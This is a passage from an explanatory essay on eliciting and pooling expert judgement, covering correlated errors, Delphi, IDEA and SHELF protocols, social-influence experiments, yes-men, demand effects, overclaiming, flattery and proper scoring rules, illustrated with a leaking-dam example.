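Everyone on these panels already counted as an expert, so the findings don't imply that a layperson could assess a leaking dam as well as an engineer. Reputation may distinguish engineers from laypeople even if it doesn't show which engineers are better calibrated. Scientists also earn citations and seniority for things other than calibration, such as new ideas or good management, and they can have distinguished careers without anyone ever checking their 90% ranges against the true values. An elicitor who invites only the most eminent people may therefore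 leave out the best-calibrated expert in the field, and much of the benefit of performance weighting depends on including that person.

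## Independent answers and group discussion

Pooling several experts' answers cancels their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. Two experts' errors are independent if knowing that one estimate is too high doesn't help you predict whether the other is too. Elicitors often have experts answer in private to keep their errors independent, but privacy doesn't guarantee independence.

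Suppose ten dam engineers have never met and answer by post, but all learned from the flawed textbook described in the first section. If you learned that one engineer's estimate was too low, you would expect the other nine to be too low as well. Answering separately prevents the engineers from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't correct the mistakes they all learned from the textbook.

In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Joshua Becker (2018) describes people with a common source as independent conditional on that source. For example, if several engineers rely on the same textbook and you could subtract the textbook's error from each answer, the remaining errors would be unrelated. The elicitor usually can't do this, because nobody knows yet that the textbook is wrong.

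Disagreement among experts doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The ten engineers might give answers from 5 to 35 days for a dam that would last 60. Conversely, experts with independent errors may agree closely because they all know the subject well. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use the diversity prediction theorem, which shows how much disagreement helps. The squared error of a group's average equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the group's diversity, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean.

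Suppose a dam would last 40 days and four engineers estimate 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their average is 35, with a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors average 150, and their diversity is 125. If a fifth engineer says 120, diversity increases tenfold to 1,256, but the average individual squared error increases to 1,400, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 25 to 144. Recruiting people who disagree therefore helps only if their answers aren't much worse than everyone else's.

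### The effective number of experts

Suppose that *n* experts have errors that average zero over many questions, each with variance σ², and that every pair of experts has errors with correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of σ², one for each expert, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*

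With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The correlated panel is therefore worth as much as a smaller panel of independent experts, whose size is

effective number = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only as accurate as that of 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent experts. In the first section, nine engineers were each typically off by 12 days, and their errors were independent, so their average was typically off by 4 days. With a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be off by 7.4 days.

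| Correlation | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so recruiting more of the same kind of expert soon adds little. Suppose the elicitor has ten engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and can add either ninety more like them or one hydrologist whose errors are just as large but unrelated to theirs. The ninety engineers would raise the effective number from 2.7 to 3.3. The hydrologist would raise it to 3.7 if given the best weight, 27%, and to 3.2 if everyone is weighted equally.

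The formula covers only shared errors that are too high on some questions and too low on others, so it leaves out a constant bias, the *b* of the first section. Test questions can reveal both problems, because the elicitor can see whether the experts' errors tend to go in the same direction, but a dozen questions give only a rough estimate of the correlation.

### What to withhold before the first answer

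Until an expert's first answer is on record, the elicitor should withhold their own view, other people's estimates, and background material containing numbers that could act as anchors. Any of these can push every expert in the same direction. Suppose a panel would have given an average of 40 days, but the elicitor mentions that the owner is planning for 10, and each expert moves a fifth of the way towards that number. The average falls to 34 days, regardless of the panel's size. The answers also move a fifth closer together, so the panel looks more certain than it otherwise would.

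An expert needs definitions, the assumptions behind the question, and basic facts such as the height of the dam. A sensible rule is to supply whatever the expert needs to understand the question and withhold whatever suggests an answer. It is harder to decide whether to share measurements, because good data reduce everyone's error but any fault in the data leads everyone to make the same error. The elicitor can ask once before showing the data and again afterwards, so that the first answers record what the experts believed before seeing it.

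### Asking one person twice

When only one expert is available, the elicitor can ask that person twice and average the answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with 428 people, who estimated facts such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. Half guessed again immediately, and the other half three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of a second person's opinion when the second guess was immediate, and roughly a third when it came three weeks later. The delay probably helped because people forgot some of their first reasoning and worked the answer out afresh.

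An elicitor who can't wait three weeks can ask the expert to assume that the first answer was wrong. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, call this dialectical bootstrapping. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half of the students then followed four steps for each event:

1. Assume that your first estimate is off the mark.
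2. Think of a few reasons why, such as a mistaken assumption.
3. Decide what those reasons imply: was the estimate too high or too low?
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

The other students simply made a second estimate. The table shows how much averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error of the first, compared with averaging the first with another student's estimate.

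| Source of the second answer | Pairs on opposite sides of the truth | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply asked again | 7.9% | 0.3 |
| Same person, following the four steps | 13.6% | 4.1 |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1 |

The four steps gave more than half the benefit of a second person, but 12 of the 50 students who followed them became less accurate. The students could see their first answers and knew that only the better of the two would count, which encourages a bold second guess. Herzog and Hertwig tested another group to rule out this incentive as the explanation. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list eight studies, the oldest from 1932, in which averaging one person's estimates increased accuracy.

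Averaging two answers can help even if the second is worse than the first. Suppose a dam would last 40 days and the engineer's first estimate is 30. The average is closer to the truth than the first estimate if the second is anywhere between 30 and 70. The second estimate can be almost three times as far off as the first and still help, provided it is wrong in the other direction.

Two students' answers fell on opposite sides of the truth only 17.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent and equally likely to be high or low, this would have happened half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, that rate implies a correlation of about 0.85, which means two students provide only as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Trivia about dates may be an extreme case, but it shows how similar the errors of people who answer alone can be. A single person's two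 answers are even more similar. The engineer with the flawed textbook will probably use it both times, unless the second step prompts some doubt about it.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Experts can also learn from each other, and the three best-known procedures for this all begin with private answers. In a Delphi study, each expert receives the same briefing and returns an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary that includes the reasons for unusually high and low answers. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

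IDEA also begins with private estimates, in the four-step format from the section on mistakes and biases. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss them in a meeting or online. They explain how they interpreted the question, share evidence, and look for reasons why the extreme answers might be right. Each expert then gives a second estimate in private, without having to agree with the others, and the analyst combines these second estimates mathematically.

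SHELF is usually run as a workshop. The experts first review a dossier of the available evidence, and each writes down their own judgements, such as a median and quartiles. The facilitator draws each person's answers as a probability curve, and the group discusses why the curves differ. The group then agrees on one curve for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator checks this curve by reading out what it implies, such as a 10% chance that the dam lasts less than five days, and adjusts it if the experts object.

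| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts exchange | Anonymous written summaries | Open discussion of anonymous estimates | Open discussion of individual curves |
| Answers after the exchange | Private, over several rounds | Private, usually once | One curve agreed by the group |
| Final result | Median or average of the last round | Mathematical combination | The agreed curve |

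ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares these and two other protocols by how they combine answers and how much the experts interact. The main disagreement is over the purpose of discussion. In IDEA, discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, after which each expert should form a separate view. Suppose one engineer says that a dam would last 10 days and another says 60, but the first assumed a full reservoir and the second a half-empty one. Once the facilitator settles which to assume, most of the gap may close without either engineer persuading the other. Lorenz and Fritz found a real case of this when they had language models estimate ransomware risks that a human panel had already estimated. The models' answers differed systematically from the experts', and the written reasons showed that the question was unclear about what to assume. After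 the researchers clarified the instructions, the two panels' estimates were consistent.

The developers of SHELF argue that experts who have heard all the evidence can weigh it better than a formula can. An average of private answers gives equal weight to an engineer who took account of a decisive new measurement and one who ignored it. In SHELF, the experts discuss the evidence and then judge what an impartial observer would believe after hearing them. They don't have to pretend that they agree, because an observer who heard two credible engineers disagree would remain uncertain and would draw a wide probability curve. This is a good answer to the objection that consensus hides disagreement, but it depends on a facilitator who can prevent the most senior person in the room from imposing their own view as the observer's.

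SHELF makes sense when an organisation needs one documented distribution and has a skilled facilitator. Otherwise, private second answers seem safer. They show the elicitor who changed their mind and by how much, which a single agreed curve doesn't.

### Experiments on social influence

Discussion tends to make experts' errors smaller but more alike. Suppose ten engineers' estimates are typically off by 12 days, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. After they talk, the typical error falls to 8 days and the correlation rises to 0.8. Each engineer is now more accurate, but the average of their estimates is still typically off by about 7 days. The typical distance between an estimate and that average has shrunk from about 10 days to less than 4. An elicitor who judged the panel's uncertainty by this spread would think the panel had become almost three times as certain.

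The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues produced a similar pattern. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everybody's answers on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two. The students earned money for answers close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

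Seeing other people's answers made the groups' answers much less diverse but did not significantly reduce the error of their averages. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers scored this from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle answers, to 0, when it lay outside all twelve. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point, so an elicitor would have to include one more answer on each side to capture the truth. The students who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who did not.

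The title's claim that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds is too strong. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' average error must fall by as much as diversity did. The students' individual answers were therefore more accurate on average after they saw the others' answers, but the range of answers became a worse guide to the uncertainty.

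Another experiment appears to contradict this one. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of three conditions. In decentralised networks, each person saw the answers of the same number of others. In centralised networks, one person had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anybody else's.

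The average answer became more accurate in the decentralised networks. In the centralised ones, the outcome depended on how accurate the central person was. Becker attributes the improvement to the more accurate members changing their answers less than the others did. Suppose a dam would last 40 days, and two engineers estimate 40 and 80 days, for an average of 60. If each moves halfway towards the other, the average stays at 60. If the accurate engineer moves only a quarter of the way, to 50, and the other moves halfway, to 60, the average improves to 55.

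The shape of the network can't explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich students all had equal influence too. The results are also closer than they look, because the error of the Zurich groups' averages fell slightly, and with only 24 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The effect of social influence also depends on the starting answers. In Zurich, a few very high guesses pulled up the averages that the students saw. Their first guesses at the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 had a median of 170 but an average of 838, and the true number was 198. A student who moved slightly from 170 towards 838 would get closer to the truth, but one who moved all the way would end up at more than four times the true number. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that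 reproduces earlier experimental results to argue that whether influence helps depends on how accurate and diverse the group is at the start, so it makes no sense to ask whether it helps in general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on the network's centralisation and the starting estimates.

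The group-level improvement may not be reliable even in decentralised networks. Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce it, though he notes the effect may have been too small to detect in such noisy data. He thinks individuals are nearly always more accurate after exchanging answers, even when the group's average hardly changes.

An elicitor can't know in advance whether influence will improve the starting answers, but can prevent anyone from becoming the centre of the network. A chief engineer who speaks first, or a facilitator who hints at the right answer, is in the same position as the central person in Becker's centralised networks. How the elicitor shares the answers seems to matter less for accuracy. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found comparable improvements whether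 people saw all the other answers or only their average. But in Zurich, the truth ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers when students saw only the average, which is a reason to share all the answers.

Madirolas and de Polavieja, in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose improving a group's estimate by taking account of who resists influence when people revise their answers. This fits the finding that accurate people revise less. However, an engineer may also refuse to revise an answer out of stubbornness or loyalty to a bad textbook. Becker adds that on yes-or-no questions, confident people are more accurate only if common knowledge favours the right answer.

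### Tests of discussion within IDEA

Participants in these experiments saw numbers without reasons, while IDEA panels also exchange evidence. Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in the forecasting tournament that also included the Good Judgment Project. Participants estimated the probabilities of world events, discussed them in groups and estimated again. Their second estimates were more accurate on average.

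Hemming, Hanea and colleagues then tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef in a 2018 study. They randomly assigned 76 participants with varying expertise to eight groups, which worked remotely. The participants predicted 14 physical and biological quantities that would later become known, so the researchers could score every answer. A group's pooled answer almost always scored better than its individual members' answers. Discussion removed ambiguities in the questions and improved both the individual and the pooled answers.

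These results support discussion with private revision, but they compare second answers only with first answers, not with the second answers of people who had no discussion. Answering twice is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, since asking the Basel students again reduced their error by only 0.3 percentage points. However, IDEA participants also have time to look things up between rounds. A trial that gave some groups the same extra time without discussion would show how much of the improvement comes from talking.

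### Estimating AI risk with IDEA

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to estimate how much language models add to the harm from cyberattacks. They divide an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability that each step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They typically ask experts how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to a model that can solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer most questions for about five difficulty levels.

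The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers while superforecasters question their reasons, and then revise their estimates. A scenario can have dozens of parameters, so the two rounds of estimates take place over a longer period instead of in one workshop. One scenario can still take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

The researchers give the experts as much background as they can, including base rates and incident reports. This makes sense when few people know both fields, but it conflicts with the IDEA guide's advice to hold back background until after the first answers. The researchers themselves also set the baseline risk without AI, then had an expert review it. As a check, they replaced three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer with false ones, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read the numbers critically,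 but it doesn't show how much the other nine anchored him.

Murray and colleagues combine answers in a way that accounts for correlated errors within one expert's judgements. An expert who is too pessimistic about one step of an attack is probably too pessimistic about the others, so they take all the estimates for a run of the calculation from the same expert. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an optimist gives each step a 10% chance of success while a pessimist gives each 50%. Averaging the experts first gives 30% for each step and 9% for the attack. Keeping each expert's estimates together gives the attack a 1% chance according to the optimist and 25% according to the pessimist, for an average of 13%.

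Panels of language models are much cheaper than human panels, and an elicitor can rerun them whenever the evidence changes. In tests by Lorenz and Fritz, two leading models' estimates correlated with known results at 0.91 to 0.98, but the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Several personas played by one model are also likely to share its errors.

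## Approval-seeking, flattery and candid answers

Collecting experts' first answers privately stops them from copying each other, but an expert may still care what happens when somebody reads the answer. Four motives can distort it. Suppose an engineer believes that a leaking dam would last 30 days.

| Motive | What the engineer does | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the elicitor | Says 45 days, because the elicitor seems to hope for a long time | Not knowing what the elicitor hopes for |
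| Protecting one's standing | Says 40 days, because everybody else does and an odd answer might look incompetent | Knowing that nobody can link the answer to a name |
| Serving an interest in the decision | Says 10 days, because the engineer's firm repairs dams | A rule that keeps the firm out of the repair work |
| Favouring whoever flatters | Endorses a colleague's estimate of 50 days, which came with praise for the engineer's early papers | Seeing the same estimate without the praise |

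Experts who want only to look accurate can still distort their answers. Good engineers' measurements are usually closer to the truth than poor engineers' measurements. If everybody expects 40 days, a reading of 5 looks like a poor engineer's work, so an engineer who gets it has a reason to report something closer to 40. The elicitor then never sees the one reading that should have caused alarm.

An adviser's interest in the decision can distort advice even when the adviser and the client want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who shares the client's preferences among projects but ignores what the client would gain by doing none of them. Suppose a dam's owner can reline its core, install a drain or leave it alone. The engineer knows the drain is the better repair here, but drains usually look like poor value, so the owner would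 do nothing if the engineer recommended one. The engineer therefore recommends the new lining, although both would have been better off with the drain.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subordinates can have a reason to echo their boss even if the boss sincerely wants the truth. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model, which works like this for a dam:

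1. A boss needs to know how many days a dam would last and has a rough opinion about it.
2. The boss hires an engineer to measure it more accurately. Careful measurement takes effort, which the boss can't observe.
3. Nobody will learn the true number, so the boss pays the engineer according to how close the report comes to the boss's own opinion. This does reward effort, because a careful measurement and the boss's opinion both tend to be near the truth.
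4. The engineer picks up hints about what the boss thinks.
5. The report that is likely to come closest to the boss's opinion is now a mixture of the measurement and the hints.

How far the report drifts depends on how good the hints are. Let *m* be the variance of the error in the measurement, *b* the variance of the error in the boss's opinion, and *h* the variance of the gap between the hints and that opinion. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the engineer knows nothing else about the dam, the best weight to put on the hints is

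*k* = (*m* + *b*)/(*m* + *b* + *h*)

Suppose the measurement is typically off by 10 days and the boss's opinion by 20, and the hints typically miss that opinion by about 22. Then *m* = 100, *b* = 400 and *h* = 500, so *k* is one half. An engineer who measures 30 days and gathers that the boss thinks it is 60 will report 45.

A boss who understands this can try to undo it by doubling the report and subtracting their own opinion. This gives the engineer's measurement plus any error in the hints, and it is typically off by 24 days instead of 10. The table shows how accurate the boss's final estimate can be if they combine this evidence with their own opinion in the best way.

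| What the boss learns from the engineer | Typical error of the boss's final estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days |
| The report, if the hints miss the boss's opinion by 10 days | 18.6 days |
| The report, if the hints miss it by 22 days | 15.5 days |
| The honest measurement | 8.9 days |

When an engineer's answers about a dam drift toward what the boss already thinks, the boss learns less about the dam, especially if the engineer knows the boss's views well. A boss who doesn't suspect this drift is even worse off, because they will take the engineer's agreement as independent confirmation.

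Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better not to pay for performance, because the pay that encourages effort also discourages honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that this trade-off can be avoided. They show that what they call an integrity contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Nyman and Cummins find that a contest between employees can itself turn them into yes-men, and that paying each on an individual contract eases the problem.

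If the engineer has no hints, the measurement is the best guess of the boss's opinion, so the engineer reports it honestly. This is another reason, besides anchoring, for a boss to keep quiet until the report is in. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Its explanation, which is a conjecture, is that their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. If this is right, telling managers to hide their views may not be enough, because a manager whose superiors treat disagreement in the team as a sign of weakness has little reason to want candid reports.

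### Hiding the hoped-for answer and testing for its influence

Participants in an experiment sometimes work out what it is meant to show and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Social desirability bias is a related problem in which people give the answer they consider respectable, whatever the researcher hopes to find. The usual precaution against demand effects is to conceal the hoped-for answer, for example by wording questions neutrally and using an interviewer who doesn't know what the client wants.

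An elicitor can't easily be sure that concealment has worked. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) suggests measuring the influence of the elicitor's apparent expectations by exaggerating it in both directions. An elicitor could tell half of a large group of engineers that the project team expects long survival times, and the other half that it expects short ones. If the two halves' answers average 44 and 38 days, the average answer without any hint should lie between those numbers. This assumes that any hint in the ordinary questionnaire is weaker than the explicit ones, and that people go along with hints instead of defying them.

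De Quidt and his colleagues tested how much people change their behaviour to please a researcher, using about 19,000 online participants and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. When they told one group that they expected participants to do more than usual and another that they expected less, the groups' behaviour differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they said that participants would be doing them a favour by doing more or less, the difference averaged 0.6 standard deviations and reached 1.06 in one task. They estimated that, in a task that required effort, pleasing the researcher was worth as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay.

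Later experiments found even less influence. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the "favour" wording to try to eliminate well-known results, including people's tendency to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Students in the laboratory would pay an average of $1.87 for a 10% chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average, and $6.33 for a 90% chance, which is worth $9. Asking for lower bids on the first lottery and higher bids on the second did not remove the pattern. The researchers could produce a false result only in large online samples where the true effect was zero. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 online participants the study's hypothesis. This changed what those participants believed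 about the study but not how they behaved.

However, the broadest evidence, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, pools 252 results from 52 studies and finds an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. In a new study, the shift could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Some people evidently go against hints, so an elicitor can't assume that the unprompted answer lies between the two prompted ones. Most participants in the newer experiments were also strangers to the researchers and had little to gain by pleasing them. An engineer who hopes that the person reading the form will award the next contract has a much stronger motive to please.

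The test with opposite hints also needs more people than most expert panels have. An elicitor would need over 900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, and about 44 in each half to detect a difference of 0.6. For a panel of ten engineers, concealment is the practical choice, and the experiments with opposite hints are mainly useful for estimating how much could go wrong without it.

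### Anonymity and permission not to know

Anonymity protects an expert's standing, and removing the interviewer gives some of the same protection. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as failed courses and checked their answers against university records. Graduates who answered online admitted to more of their poor results than those interviewed by telephone.

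However, Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2012 that complete anonymity made people's answers less accurate and more careless, though it sometimes led them to admit more embarrassing things. People have less reason to take care over an answer that they know nobody can trace to them. De Quidt and colleagues note that in experiments on generosity, some researchers found that people gave differently when the experimenter couldn't see their choices, while others found little effect. Elaborate secrecy may also suggest to people that the researcher expects them to do something they would rather hide.

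A good compromise for an expert panel is to hide each expert's name from the client and the other experts, while a facilitator keeps a list linking names to answers. The experts can then speak freely about a project the client favours, such as a dam, and the facilitator can still ask for their reasons and score them on test questions.

Experts protecting their standing may also give a number when they have no idea. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found in the 1990s that people's answers to general knowledge questions were right much more often when they could leave questions blank than when they had to answer them all. An elicitor can say at the start that nobody is expected to know every answer, and accept a blank without asking why.

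Permission to say "I don't know" is easy to abuse. Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that offering a "no opinion" option in surveys attracted people who didn't want to make the effort to answer, and that the remaining answers were no more reliable. With experts, it helps to ask first for a range as wide as they like. An engineer who expects a collapse in "between 2 days and 2 years" admits to knowing little but still rules out a collapse within hours.

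### Catching claims to knowledge with invented terms

Some people won't admit ignorance even when they have nothing to lose by it. An elicitor can identify them by asking experts which technical terms they recognise and including a few that don't exist. Derek Phillips and Kevin Clancy did this with invented consumer goods in 1972, and Delroy Paulhus and a colleague turned the idea into an overclaiming questionnaire in 1990 (Weaver and Prelec, 2013, *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*).

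Paulhus separated knowledge from boasting with a calculation from signal detection theory. Suppose an engineer sees 20 real terms about dams and 10 invented ones, such as the "Harlow seepage index". Let *H* be the share of real terms the engineer claims to recognise and *F* the share of invented ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. The engineer's ability to tell real terms from invented ones is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and their tendency to claim knowledge is [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

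| Engineer | Real terms recognised | Invented terms recognised | Ability to tell them apart | Tendency to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Boastful | 19 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The boastful engineer claims to recognise more real terms than the modest one but knows no more. Paulhus and colleagues reported in 2003 that the ability score correlated with intelligence, while the tendency to claim familiarity was correlated with traits such as narcissism.

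Experts may be especially prone to overclaiming. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how much they knew about 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualised credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. The same was true in another experiment, in which the researchers warned participants that some terms would not exist. To test whether feeling expert was the cause, they gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist.

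The warning should have deterred anyone who was bluffing, so some of these people probably believed their own claims. They may have assumed that because they knew a lot about finance, they must have come across the term. Invented terms are therefore a useful check on self-rated expertise, but one false claim proves little, since an engineer might mistake the "Harlow seepage index" for a real measure with a similar name. Experts may also resent the trick, so the elicitor should explain it afterwards.

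### Praise, rapport and flattery

An elicitor's praise improves answers when it rewards effort, but biases them when it rewards a particular answer. In the 1970s, Charles Cannell and colleagues at the University of Michigan had interviewers thank people for thinking carefully about questions on their health, and ask those who answered hastily to take more time. People then reported more, and in greater detail. In 1956, Donald Hildum and Roger Brown interviewed people by telephone about Harvard's general education policy. When the interviewer said "good" after answers on one side of the issue, people gave more answers on that side. Saying "mm-hmm" had no such effect.

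Rapport carries a similar risk. A nervous expert may need some friendliness before admitting to doubts, but an expert who likes the elicitor has more reason to want the elicitor's approval. In a study of welfare mothers published in 1968, Carol Weiss compared their answers with official records. The mothers gave more false answers that made them look respectable when the interviewer reported good rapport. An elicitor can get most of the benefit of friendliness without that risk by saying "thank you, that's a clear explanation" after every answer, in the same tone whether the number is 5 days or 500.

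Praise also changes how its recipient judges other people and things. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published an experiment in 1997 in which students played a guessing game with a computer. Some students believed the computer's praise reflected their performance, while others received the same praise after being told it had nothing to do with how they played. Both groups felt better about their own performance and rated the computer more highly than students who received neutral feedback, and the effect was nearly as strong among those who knew the praise was unrelated to their play.

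People see through flattery of others more easily than flattery of themselves. Roos Vonk found in 2002 that people complimented by an ingratiating person thought better of that person than onlookers did. In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a clothes shop's advertisement that complimented their sense of style. Readers who had time to think discounted the compliment because the shop obviously wanted their money, but their rapid judgements of the shop remained more favourable than their considered ones.

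These experiments mostly concern liking, but an elicitor also needs to know whether flattery harms judgements of fact. In a 2011 study of American chief executives, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern reported that those who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues thought more highly of their own strategic judgement, and were less likely to change strategy when their company did badly. The study was observational, and stubborn executives may simply attract flatterers. Still, its results fit the experiments and give no sign that experience or seniority protects people from flattery. Asking experts to ignore praise is therefore a weak safeguard.

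### Why the quadratic score rewards the true probability

When it will soon be known whether an event happened, an elicitor can give the expert a reason to be honest by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the expert's expected payment is highest when they report the probability they actually believe.

Perhaps the simplest payment rule is not proper. Suppose the elicitor pays *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't, where *q* is the reported probability. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a payment of 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This rises with *q*, so the expert does best to claim certainty.

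The quadratic score instead pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't, which is one minus the Brier score for that event. If the expert's true probability is *p*, then

expected score = *p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²)

= 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*²

= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The report *q* affects only the last term, which subtracts the squared distance between *q* and the expert's belief *p*. The expected score is therefore highest when *q* = *p*. The table shows this for an expert whose belief is 0.7.

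| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 |

Exaggerating costs the expert 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which the report differs from the belief.

The rule works only if the expert cares solely about the expected score. Suppose the elicitor pays £1,000 times the score, but the expert also gains £20, or approval worth as much, for every ten percentage points added to the report. The expert's best report is then *p* + *a*/(2*s*), where *p* is the probability the expert believes, *a* is the outside gain from moving the report from 0 to 1, and *s* is the sum that multiplies the score. Here *a* is £200 and *s* is £1,000, so an expert who believes 70% will say 80%. Doubling *s* to £2,000 would reduce the distortion from ten percentage points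 to five.

Someone who dislikes risk has another reason to misreport. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 whatever happens, which they may prefer to a gamble between 0.91 and 0.51. Economists address this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. An expert who wants the prize then only needs to maximise their overall chance of winning it, and honest reporting does that however much they dislike risk.

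### When explaining the payment makes people less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the prize version on students in Pittsburgh. They told each student the probability that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 80%, and then asked the student to report it. The correct report was obvious, so any other number counted as false. They told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize, but showed only some students how their chances depended on the report.

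| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

More than half of the false reports in the top row's last column lay between the true chance and 50%. The numbers on the screen made this tempting. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 70% loses 5 percentage points if the urn is red but gains 15 if it is blue. Overall, this lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%, an expected loss of 8 cents. Some students said they stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

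A fourth group started without the numbers and gradually learned them from the results of each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked students only to choose between the pairs of chances, most still did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. The numbers themselves, rather than confusion about the question, seem to have caused most of the extra false reports. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data and includes no new experiment.

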